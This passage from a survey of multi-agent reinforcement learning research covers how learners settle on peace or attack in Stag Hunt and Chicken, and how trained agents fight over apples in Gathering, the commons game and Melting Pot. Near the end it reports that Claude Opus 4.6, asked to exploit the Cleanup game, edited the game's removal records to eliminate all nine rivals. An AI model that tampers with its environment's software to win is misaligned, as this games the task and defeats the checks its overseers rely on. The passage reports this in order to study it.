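The size of a basin also depends on how agents learn. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) calculates it for a smooth model in which actions that score above average gradually become more common. In a Stag Hunt where hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, about 26% of starting points lead both to hunt stag.

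In a symmetric game between two agents, the risk-dominant outcome is the one that an agent loses more by abandoning alone. In the example, an agent loses R − T = 3 by abandoning peace and P − S = 4 by abandoning mutual attack, so mutual attack is risk-dominant. Peace is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both agents a higher payoff. If S is 3, an agent loses only 1 by abandoning mutual attack, and peace is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant.

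The earlier test, which finds the better reply to a partner equally likely to attack or hold back, gives the same answer. The comparison of 5 with 5.5 at the start of training was an example of this test. In two-player games like this one, the risk-dominant outcome also has the larger basin. This is not always true in larger groups. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin.

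### What happens when agents keep making mistakes

Basins show where learning leads from a given starting point. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied where a population spends its time in the long run if its members keep making occasional mistakes.

Suppose 100 agents meet at random and nearly always choose the better reply to the current mix of behaviour. Without mistakes, a population that starts out peaceful or violent stays that way. In the running example, 43 simultaneous mistaken attacks would make attack the better reply and tip a peaceful population into violence, while a return to peace would require 58 agents to hold back by mistake at once. When mistakes are rare and independent, 58 at once is far less likely than 43, so the population spends nearly all its time in mutual attack. More generally, in symmetric games with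 two actions and two stable outcomes, the outcome that takes fewer mistakes to reach, called the risk-dominant outcome, prevails.

Young (1993) modelled agents with less information, who respond to a random sample of recent play and occasionally make mistakes. In games of this kind, they also end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) quantifies a similar process. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who chases hares always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 1. They take turns reconsidering, and each usually picks the action that has the higher reward at that moment. With a lot of noise in their choices, they spend 26% of the time hunting stag together and 43% both chasing hares. With less noise, the figures are 12% and 85%. With very little, both chase hares 99.995% of the time. Longer training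 or a larger network would not change this, because the preference for hares comes from the learning process itself.

Other learning processes can favor the opposite outcome. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two learning rules in a two-stage Stag Hunt, using 100 runs to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Agents trained with the rule that Garrido-Merchán used settled on hunting hares, while those trained with the other rule settled on hunting the stag.

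The source of the noise also matters. Geng and colleagues studied Q-learners that update from small batches of experience, so a lucky or unlucky batch can mislead them. In the running example, an agent that normally attacks learns about waiting only from its occasional experiments, which earn either 0 or 10. A few lucky results can make waiting look excellent. An agent that normally waits earns either 4 or 7 when it experiments with attacking, so its estimate for attacking is much steadier. When exploration is rare, their condition compares (R − T)(R − S) with (P − S)(T − P). In the example, these are 30 and 12, which favours peace even though mutual attack is risk-dominant.

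This advantage may take too long to matter. The expected time before agents escape mutual attack by chance grows exponentially with batch size, and with batches of a few hundred samples it would exceed any realistic training run. In simulations of a different Stag Hunt where every agent began by defecting, Geng and colleagues did find that smaller batches led to cooperation sooner.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents remember the last round. Between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to cooperation sustained by the threat of retaliation, depending on how gradually the agents learn.

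### Attitudes to risk

All the agents so far care only about average reward. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average with

(1/β) ln E[e^(βx)],

where x is the payoff and E means the average over what the partner might do. A positive β gives extra weight to good results and makes an agent risk-seeking. A negative β gives extra weight to bad results and makes it risk-averse. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

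In the running example, an agent with β = 0.1 and a random partner values waiting at 6.2 and attacking at 5.6, so it prefers to wait. An agent with β = −0.1 values waiting at 3.8 and attacking at 5.4, so it prefers to attack. Waiting is riskier because it can earn nothing, while attacking always earns at least 4.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this difference carries over to the long run in large populations that rarely make mistakes. Sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the outcome with a higher payoff for everyone, and sufficiently risk-averse agents settle on the action with the better worst case. In the model with random mistakes, agents in the example need to be only slightly risk-seeking to favour peace, with the switch at a β of about 0.044. Raising S to 3 makes ordinary learners peaceful, but very risk-averse ones still attack, because the worst result of waiting is 3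 and the worst result of attacking is 4.

Caution can therefore make an agent more aggressive in games like the Stag Hunt, where attacking is the safe choice. In Chicken, the worst outcome comes from attacking, so a cautious agent would hold back.

### Attack as a skill

In these simple games, an agent attacks just by choosing to, but in the apple game it must find its rival, line up its beam and hit the rival twice. An untrained agent rarely manages this. Even with the rival already in line, an agent that picks randomly from eight actions has a 1 in 8 chance of firing on any step and a 1 in 64 chance of firing on two steps in a row. Most of its shots hit nothing and use up a step it could have spent moving towards an apple.

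A random agent attacks half the time in the simple game but is almost harmless on a map, so learning on a map starts from a different place. If the payoffs resemble a Stag Hunt, waiting near a random rival earns close to R, and learning should begin well inside the range of starting points that lead to peace. Preemption becomes worthwhile only after some rival has learned to aim, and in a Stag Hunt an agent gains nothing by being the first to learn. An agent attacking out of greed doesn't face this obstacle. If tagging a harmless rival is rewarded, the first agent to learn how benefits immediately, and the others then have something to fear. This reasoning rests on the payoffs rather than on experiments, and some lucky early hits could upset it.

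Attacking is even harder to learn because the reward for a successful attack is delayed. Q-learning passes the value of the extra apples back through the sequence of actions one step at a time. The agent must first learn that being alone with the apples is valuable, then that the second hit is valuable, and only then that the first hit and the turn that lined it up are too. An agent that rarely completes the sequence learns this slowly.

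The benefits of restraint can be even harder to learn. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) tests Q-learners in games where the fair solution is to take turns winning. With three agents, the learners scored 0.146 on a measure of turn-taking, compared with 0.359 for agents acting at random. They did badly even with a discount factor of 0.999, which barely reduces the value of later rewards. An agent that let another win would benefit only several episodes later, and the learning rule could not connect that benefit to the earlier choice. A similar problem could affect agents with beams. Tagging a rival brings extra apples within the same episode, but holding fire may help mainly by letting the rival learn, over many episodes, that it can hold fire too.

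### Rivals that keep changing

An average over past encounters predicts a rival's behavior poorly once the rival has changed. Many deep-learning agents use experience replay, which means they store their experience and learn from random samples of it. Garrido-Merchán points out that when several agents learn at once, the stored experience comes from policies the agents no longer use.

In the running example, suppose that half of an agent's stored encounters date from when its rival attacked in 95% of moves, and half from after the rival became peaceful and attacked in only 5%. On average the rival attacked in half of its moves, so attacking appears to earn 5.5 and waiting only 5. The agent therefore keeps attacking, although against the rival as it is now, waiting would earn 9.5 and attacking 6.85. These attacks may teach the rival to become hostile again. Old experience can also make an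 agent too trusting if most of it dates from before the rival learned to aim.

Tracking the partner's behaviour explicitly may not help much. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes experiments by Claus and Boutilier in which agents kept a separate estimate for each combination of their own action and their partner's. These agents often performed about as well as agents that ignored the partner's choice. To choose an action, they averaged the estimates over what they believed the partner would do, and the average was nearly the same as the value a simpler agent learns directly.

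Self-play adds another difficulty, because an agent that becomes more aggressive instantly faces a more aggressive rival. High scores can also mislead because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, a score against a training partner measures how well the pair does together, not how good either agent's policy is. Two agents that have learned to wait for each other will score well even if neither has learned how to respond to an unfamiliar, hostile agent. Pairing agents from separate training runs can expose this weakness.

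### One agent goes straight, the other gives way

Two identical learners can also end up behaving differently. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) placed two agents at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent earned a reward for reaching the opposite side and received a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving by the wrong side, plus a small penalty for every step. Each saw its own position, the other's position, its target edge, and recent frames that showed movement. Both learned with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

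The researchers tried two symmetric layouts, one where the agents started face to face and one where their paths crossed at right angles. In each layout, one agent learned to go straight to its target. The other learned to step aside when they met head-on, and to wait for the first to pass when their paths crossed. The fair solution would have been for both to make a small detour.

Neither agent had any built-in advantage. Whichever happened to find the reward first learned to take the shortest path, and the other then learned to give way. An agent gets the most reward by going straight while the other gives way and somewhat less by giving way itself, while a collision is worst for both. Once the agents have settled into these roles, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

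These payoffs resemble Chicken, where small differences between learners can grow. Suppose one agent attacks in 60% of encounters and the other in 40%, with the Chicken payoffs given earlier. The less aggressive agent averages 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from attacking, so it learns to hold back more. Its rival averages 2.2 from holding back and 2.4 from attacking, so it learns to attack more. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, each agent learns to do what the other does.

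The "aggressive" agent in this experiment refuses to give way but cannot attack. The other agent responds to the danger by yielding, which is the opposite of preemption. The paper shows that such roles can arise, but not how reliably, because it does not report the number of training runs or the size of the rewards and penalties.

A larger experiment shows more clearly how arbitrary the roles are. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. An agent got 5 for attacking a rival that yielded, −2 for yielding to an attacker, 0 if both yielded and −10 if both attacked. It could see only which agent it was facing.

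Within each population, agents learned to attack some of the others consistently and yield to the rest. The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, although they all had the same rules and learning algorithm. Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing each other. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to identify their opponents, the differences between dominant and subordinate agents shrank. Agents that cannot tell their rivals apart can still settle into a stable mix of attacking and yielding, but they may do worse on average than if none of them attacked. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two animals contest a prize worth 2, and the loser of a fight has 4 subtracted from its payoff. In the stable mix, half the population fights and the average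 payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 if nobody fought.

Rachum and colleagues also moved some trained agents into groups of beginners. Two experienced agents were enough for four beginners to learn the ranks of the agents they replaced, with a median accuracy of 80%. The experienced agents attacked anyone they were used to dominating, so a beginner that fought back usually received the worst payoff. The beginners thus learned whom to attack and whom to avoid based on ranks established before they joined.

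## When do trained agents attack over scarce resources?

Rachum and colleagues chose in advance how much reward their agents would get for attacking. In Gathering, the apple game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, an attack brings no direct reward. Whether it benefits the attacker depends on how quickly apples grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. Leibo and colleagues varied both and trained agents in each version.

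### The Gathering experiment

An apple disappears when an agent collects it and grows back after a fixed number of steps, so the supply cannot collapse the way it can in the commons game of *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Two hits from the beam remove a rival. The attacker can gain only the apples that the absent rival would have taken, or those that the attacker would have missed if the rival had tagged it first.

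The agents trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They fired more often in versions where apples grew back slowly or where tagged agents were removed for longer.

These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. This could be because each agent's attacks made holding fire less rewarding for the other, or because both agents were getting better at aiming.

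The firing rate counts shots, not hits, and doesn't show why an agent fired. One image in the paper shows an agent pointing its beam at the place where apples grow back while its rival approaches from the south. The agent could be attacking its rival or guarding the apples.

### Why "conflict-cost" is a misleading name

Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict-cost", which makes it sound like a deterrent to fighting, but only the tagged agent is harmed, and the attacker benefits from its absence. A longer removal makes a hit more valuable to land and more harmful to receive, so greed and fear both increase.

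An invented example shows how. Suppose that apples are scarce, so two peaceful agents each pick 0.05 apples per step, while an agent on its own picks 0.08. When a tagged agent returns, an aggressive rival needs 10 steps to tag it again and picks nothing in that time. A peaceful victim picks 0.08 apples per step during those 10 steps. If both agents are aggressive, neither picks anything until one has tagged the other, and each wins half of these exchanges. Over 1,000 steps, the payoffs are:

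| Steps out of the game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | −10 | −20 |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 50 | 72 | 8 | 36 | 22 | 28 |

If an attack removes the rival for 10 steps, the attacker spends as long hunting the rival as it does alone with the apples, so it would do better to ignore the rival. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the removal lasts 30 steps, and a more severe one at 90.

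Increasing the supply of apples has a different effect. Suppose that apples grow back so fast that an agent picks 0.2 per step whether or not its rival is present. With a removal of 90 steps, R is 200, T is 180, S is 20 and P is 90. Greed falls to −20 because the attacker can't pick apples any faster with the rival gone. Fear rises to 70 because a tagged agent now misses many more apples. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which an agent should attack only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 22%.

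In this example, agents have no reason to attack a peaceful rival when resources are plentiful, but an attack does as much harm as it would under scarcity. Learners might therefore stay peaceful among themselves, but they might not if a hostile agent joined the game.

### From trained policies to a payoff table

In the real game, Leibo and colleagues had to estimate the payoffs by playing trained policies against each other. They did this in four steps:

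1. Train agents in versions with plentiful apples and short removals to get peaceful policies, and in versions with scarce apples and long removals to get aggressive ones.
2. Draw one peaceful and one aggressive policy for each of the two players.
3. Play the policies against each other for an episode and enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
4. Repeat with new draws until the averages in the cells settle.

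They repeated the procedure for each combination of regrowth time and removal time. Some combinations produced no dilemma, either because mutual attack was no worse than mutual peace or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, since a successful tag usually removes both a competitor and a source of danger.

One weakness of this method is that the policies were trained in different environments. A peaceful policy trained among peaceful rivals has had little practice at dodging, so it may do worse against an aggressive policy than a peaceful agent that has been shot at more often. That would make S too low and fear look larger than it is.

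A partial replication partly addresses this concern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained all their agents in a single version of Gathering, where apples took 40 steps to grow back and a removal lasted 20. They also used a different learning method, called actor-critic, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. They produced aggressive policies by rewarding each agent only for its own apples, and peaceful ones by adding half of the other agent's reward to its own. They then blended the two kinds of policy in different proportions and played the blends against each other.

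The payoffs again fitted a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent earned more by becoming less cooperative, but the pair earned more in total when both became more cooperative. This result can't be due to training the peaceful agents in a richer world. But the peaceful agents still learned alongside other peaceful agents, so they too may have been unusually easy targets. Because Wang and colleagues kept both times fixed, their experiment does not test whether scarcity or longer removals cause aggression.

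A small change in the rules can also change the outcome of fighting. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a later variant of Gathering in which two agents could tag each other in the same step. Some trained pairs kept doing this, so neither could earn any reward. The researchers treated this as an error and removed it. Fear in the original game depends on aggressive agents taking turns to tag each other, because otherwise an agent that fires back earns no more than one that doesn't.

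### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the rules the same and varied the agents. Three properties affected how often agents fired in Gathering.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, which the researchers attributed to the delay between tagging a rival and benefiting from it. In the invented example with scarce apples and a removal of 90 steps, an attacker loses 10 steps of picking, then gains an extra 0.03 apples per step while the rival is away. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the loss at about 0.5 apples and the gain at about 1.6, so it attacks. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the loss at about 0.3 apples and the gain at only 0.1, so it keeps picking. When apples were very plentiful in the real experiment, even the most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. A single agent couldn't pick apples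 as fast as they grew back, so it gained nothing by removing a rival.

Agents were less aggressive when they learned from a store of a million past steps instead of the default 100,000 (100 episodes). Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gives an agent more experience of its rival's policy, which helps it dodge more than it helps it aim. Firing is less worthwhile if shots miss more often.

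Another possible explanation is that a larger store keeps outdated experience for longer, which can make an agent too trusting. A million steps is only 2.5% of a 40-million-step run, so this effect could not matter for long. But the firing rates diverged early in training, when the effect might have mattered most.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a rival, which a small network may not learn to do well.

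All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment measured only how often agents fired. Recording how often agents dodged and how many shots hit would show whether a larger store improves dodging and a larger network improves aim.

### When cooperation is the harder skill

Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents less selfish in another game, Wolfpack, so larger networks do not simply make agents more selfish. In Wolfpack, two learning agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The larger reward represents the benefit of guarding the carcass together, since a lone wolf may lose it to scavengers. The uncooperative choice in this game is to hunt alone, not to attack the other wolf.

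The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share a capture from further apart. Some learned to find each other first and then go after the prey together, and others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner to arrive. The payoff tables for Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

In both games, agents cooperated less when they were more far-sighted and more when they had a larger store of experience. But larger networks had opposite effects, leading to more shooting in Gathering and more joint hunting in Wolfpack, where coordinating with a partner is harder than chasing the prey alone. A larger network seems to help an agent learn whichever behaviour is more complicated. A payoff table cannot show this difference, since both games can produce the table of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

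A later experiment without attacks also suggests that difficulty can outweigh payoffs. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid and used the same payoff-table method to check which were social dilemmas. Two agents got 25 each for catching the stag together. An agent got 2 for gathering a plant and lost 1 if it met the stag alone. These rewards strongly favour hunting. In a single-decision game, an agent should gather plants only if its partner is more than 88% likely to do so.

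In all four versions where the stag walked towards the nearest agent, the agents learned to hunt it together at least some of the time. In three of the four where it moved at random, they learned to gather plants almost exclusively, and earned about 4 between them when a successful hunt would have earned 50. A randomly moving stag is presumably harder for two untrained agents to catch at the same moment, so they rarely get the reward that would teach them to hunt.

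In Gathering, by contrast, attacking is harder to learn than staying peaceful, so a simple agent may stay peaceful under rules and rewards that would lead a more capable learner to attack.

### A crowd instead of a pair

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform for training up to a million agents on one server. In one of its demonstrations, a gathering game, agents can eat food or kill other agents to keep the food for themselves. The trained agents rushed to the food at first, but when two came close to each other, each tried to kill the other.

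This shows that fighting over food can also emerge among many agents. But Zheng and colleagues published only a short demonstration, with no attack rates and no comparison between worlds where food was plentiful and worlds where it was scarce, so it provides little evidence about when such fighting emerges. An attack on a close neighbour could also be either self-defence or a way to remove a competitor.

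The agents in this demonstration shared one neural network, although each had its own identity code. Sharing a network did not make them cooperate. The platform assigns each reward to the agents involved in the event that earned it, so the network can learn that killing a neighbour benefits the killer, even if every agent then acts on this.

### Language models that write the policies

*Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026) returned to Gathering, this time asking large language models to write an agent's policy as a short computer program. Ten agents ran the program on a 38-by-16 map with about 120 places where apples grow. Apples took 25 steps to grow back, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. The model revised its program three times, each time after seeing the current version and its test results.

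Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace (the average number of agents in play). In both cases, Gallego instructed the model to maximise the reward per agent and told it that all agents would run the same code.

In the programs Gallego examined, a model given only reward divided the map into vertical strips, one for each agent, but also wrote several levels of combat rules, including rules for chasing opponents that had already been hit and firing at them. A model also given the social measures assigned each apple to the agent with the shortest path to it, and no agent ever fired. Gallego concludes that the extra information steers models away from wasteful aggression.

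The scores only weakly support that conclusion. The table shows how many apples all ten agents collected per step, averaged over repeated runs, with the range in brackets.

| Model | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) |

The averages are almost the same for both kinds of feedback. The evidence about attacks comes from excerpts of representative programs, without a count of how many programs fired under each kind. The prompt may also have discouraged attacks by including a sample program that never fires, and encouraged them by including ready-made functions for finding and aiming at opponents.

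Gemini's programs had little to gain from fighting because they already collected about 95% of the apples the map can supply. The map has 120 places that each yield an apple every 25 steps, for a total of about 4.8 apples per step.

Attacks were unlikely to survive in this experiment for a more basic reason. Tagging another agent can at most move apples from one copy of the program to another, and aiming uses up steps. The model receives only results for the whole group, in which the attacker's gain and the victim's loss cancel out, so an attack that would benefit a selfish agent looks wasteful. The follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), similarly notes that a shared program replaces the conflict between individual and group interests with a coordination problem.

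In that study, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 improved the whole process by rewriting the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing models used. In four runs of a four-agent version of Gathering, starting scores ranged from 0.03 to 2.42 apples per step, and final scores were all between 2.47 and 2.52. The resulting programs divided the map into territories and sent agents to wait beside apples that were about to grow back. The coding agent also added explicit advice to the prompt that self-play implies never using the beam.

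That advice is correct for copies of one program scored as a group, but it would be risky for an agent facing strangers, because a program that never fires may have no way to counter one that does. Gallego proposes experiments in which agents run different code as future work. The peaceful programs show that language models can find a good way to share apples, but whether the models would keep to it against a selfish rival is still untested.

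Gallego pitted one agent against nine others in a separate test of cheating, using a game called Cleanup. Apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, and an agent loses a point each time it cleans. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to exploit the game's software. One of the programs it wrote permanently removed all nine rivals by changing the game's record of how long each had to stay out.

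The attack raised the attacker's score from 17 to 103 against rivals that only collected apples. Against rivals that also cleaned the river, its score was 104 without the attack and 103 with it. The attacker gained the dead rivals' share of the apples, but there were far fewer apples with no one left to clean the river.

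## What happens to a whole group when its members can disable one another?

In Cleanup, an attacker gained nothing by removing nine rivals that had been cleaning the river, because few apples grew without them. When agents only harvest, removing some of them can leave more for the others. Agents only harvest in the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Julien Perolat and colleagues, and they collected more apples as a group after they began to fight.

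### Apples that need neighbours

Twelve agents share an open map. As in Gathering, each learns separately and earns reward only from apples. One hit from the beam removes a rival for 25 steps but doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

Unlike in Gathering, the apple supply can collapse, because an apple grows back only if other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance of regrowth per step is 10% with five or more neighbours, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that agents have picked bare won't regrow for the rest of the episode.

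To see what this rule rewards, suppose a patch has five places for apples, all within two squares of one another, and an agent always leaves a fixed number of apples and picks any others as soon as they grow.

| Apples always left | Chance per step that each missing apple grows back | Average harvest over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 50 |
| 3 | 5% | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 30 |
| 1 | 1% | 40 |
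| 0 | 0% | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself should leave three apples unpicked. When Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, another agent may take any apple left hanging, so each agent has a reason to pick it now, even though everyone shares the loss of future apples.

### Less peace, more apples

An individual agent's reward says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

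- Efficiency is the total reward that the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 500 if the harvest is steady and much lower if agents strip the map early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. If each of the twelve spent a quarter of the episode out of the game, peace would be 9.

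Unlike the firing rate in Gathering, peace depends only on successful hits.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random, yet the group's efficiency was already near its peak. They gradually learned to head for the areas where apples were densest. Tagging brought no benefit they could detect, so they quickly learned not to do it, and peace rose.

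From about episode 900, every agent harvested as fast as it could. By around step 500 of an episode, they had picked every apple and none could regrow. At its lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when its members moved at random.

The agents began fighting at about episode 1,500, when they discovered that tagging a rival while very few apples are left keeps it from taking them. As training continued, they learned to tag even when apples were more and more plentiful. As with the rising firing rates in Gathering, the cause could be either better aim or a growing disadvantage to holding fire, and the four measures cannot distinguish between the two.

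As peace declined, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to fewer agents harvesting at once. Each removal took an agent off the map for 25 steps, which gave the apples time to grow back. The agents tagged rivals to get more apples for themselves, and the recovery was a side effect, since none had learned to conserve apples for the group.

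A comparison run without the beam supports this account. Agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower. But tagging also relieves pressure on the apples because attackers spend steps chasing and aiming instead of picking. Training a smaller group without a beam would show how much of the recovery comes from having fewer agents alone.

The effect also depends on what the beam does. In earlier laboratory experiments on shared resources, people could pay a fee to reduce another participant's score. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) uses a similar rule for learning agents, in which the shooter loses 1 point per shot and the target loses 50 if hit. A score penalty can discourage overharvesting, but it does not in itself remove a harvester from the map.

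Even when the beam removes rivals, the commons may not recover. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of worlds for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners. One of them is a harsher commons, where sixteen agents can tag one another and apples grow back with a chance of at most 2.5% per step. After a billion steps of training, agents that had learned from their own rewards collected about 16 apples each per episode, while agents acting at random collected 30.

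### The price of being unarmed

A two-by-two table is enough to show the incentives for two agents. For larger groups, Perolat and colleagues used a diagram that Schelling devised for choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. It plots the average rewards of taggers and non-taggers against the number of non-taggers. The non-taggers in this experiment could not tag, so the gap between the two lines shows how much reward an agent loses by lacking that ability.

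After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the rewards of all the other agents, whether or not they could tag. Presumably this was because a non-tagger harvests as much as it can and never removes other agents.

After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix of the two. An agent with a choice should therefore tag no matter what the others do, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to tag. But the average reward across the group was highest with seven non-taggers. When there were more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers, who had one fewer rival that could tag them, and hurt the other non-taggers.

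Greed and fear both give agents a reason to tag here, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But this group did best with some tagging, while a group in a Prisoner's Dilemma does best if everyone holds back. The group's problem was that no agent had a reason to be one of the seven that went without tagging.

Researchers have since used the same kind of diagram for language-model agents. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), the two types of agent run on the same model and differ only in whether they are prompted to care about the whole group or only about their own score. A gap between their rewards therefore reflects their assigned roles rather than which agents have a weapon, as in the 2017 experiment.

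### Territories and walls

In another run, Perolat and colleagues gave only one of the twelve agents a working beam. That agent took over part of the map and used the beam to keep the others out. It covered a smaller area than they did and collected more apples. The others could not tag it back, which matters when judging why it attacked them.

The armed agent also harvested its territory sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. An agent that can keep others out will get to pick the apples it leaves, so it has the same reason for restraint as an agent on its own.

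To see what happens when every agent can disable the others, the researchers built maps divided into regions. Three of these maps had the same arrangement of apples but different walls. In the first, each region was walled and had a single entrance. In the second, each region had two additional entrances, and the third map had no walls. Rewards were more unequal on the single-entrance map, where the first agent to learn how to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Learning first brought no such advantage on the other two maps.

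Whether the advantage lasted depended on the map. Perolat and colleagues identified the most successful agent in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up on the single-entrance map with equal regions. They never caught up on a fourth map, where one region's apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

A single entrance makes a region easier to defend, but these experiments compared equality and do not show whether easier defence led to fewer attacks.

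### Peaceful groups and hostile visitors

Melting Pot also tests the effects of walls and of unfamiliar agents joining a group. Leibo and colleagues trained some groups on each agent's own reward and others on reward shared across the group. They then stopped all learning and replaced some members with unfamiliar agents that tagged often. The table shows the average number of apples per tested agent for one of the three learning methods. The other two produced the same broad pattern.

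| Map and visitors | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open map, no visitors | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open map, 2 of 16 are visitors | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Open map, 6 of 16 are visitors | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Rooms one agent can guard, no visitors | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Rooms one agent can guard, 2 of 16 are visitors | 96.8 | 26.0 |
| Rooms one agent can guard, 6 of 16 are visitors | 91.4 | 16.3 |

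On the open map, groups that shared rewards avoided overharvesting, but two visitors cut their harvest by almost two-thirds. Tagging may not account for the whole loss, because the visitors also harvested unsustainably. Selfish groups had little harvest left to lose because they had already ruined their own commons.

On the map with rooms, the selfish agents did much better and lost only 8% of their harvest to six visitors. An agent that holds a room can tag intruders as they come down the corridor and leave apples to regrow with little risk that others will take them. This works only if one agent can guard the room alone. When each room had two entrances and needed two guards, selfish agents averaged 21 apples without visitors, while agents trained on shared reward averaged 45.

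Another Melting Pot world, Territory: Rooms, makes attacks irreversible. Nine agents start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming the blocks that form the walls. After 100 steps, a claimed block begins to yield reward at random times, about once every 100 steps. Two hits from the beam destroy a block permanently. One hit on an agent removes it for the rest of the episode and cancels all its claims.

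A peaceful division is easy to find, since each agent can claim the blocks around its own room. But a victim can never retaliate, and fighting can spread. An agent that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended, which gives others a reason to invade it.

The hostile visitors in this world received no reward for attacking. They became fairly aggressive while training alongside other agents that were rewarded for using the beam aggressively and destructively. An agent can thus learn aggression from training with aggressive agents, even if its own rewards are ordinary.

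Agents trained with an actor-critic method on their own rewards averaged 236 among themselves. With one hostile agent in the group, the other eight averaged 186, and a single agent placed among eight hostile ones averaged 27. But an agent trained specifically for that last situation averaged 273. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best approach is often to wait for the hostile agents to fight and then claim the land of those removed.

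The scenario with one hostile visitor is meant to expose groups that divide the land fairly but have forgotten how to defend themselves. This is a plausible danger, but the published scores do not measure self-defence separately. They also include no comparison with a peaceful visitor, so part of the drop from 236 to 186 might come from the visitor being unfamiliar rather than hostile.

### Paying a rival to stay away

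Agents can interfere with one another without weapons, and sometimes handing over resources prevents it. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents to gather fruit and greens. Eating both at once earned 1 point per step, and eating only one kind earned 0.1. The two foods grew on opposite sides of the map, and heavy penalties for being in the dark drove the agents to a campfire every night.

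The agents could not attack and had no built-in way to trade, but they could drop food and pick it up. After a long period without any exchange, they learned to swap food in pairs. Each agent dropped half a unit on its own square, and then the two changed places. In four of the first five runs, they formed two trading pairs.

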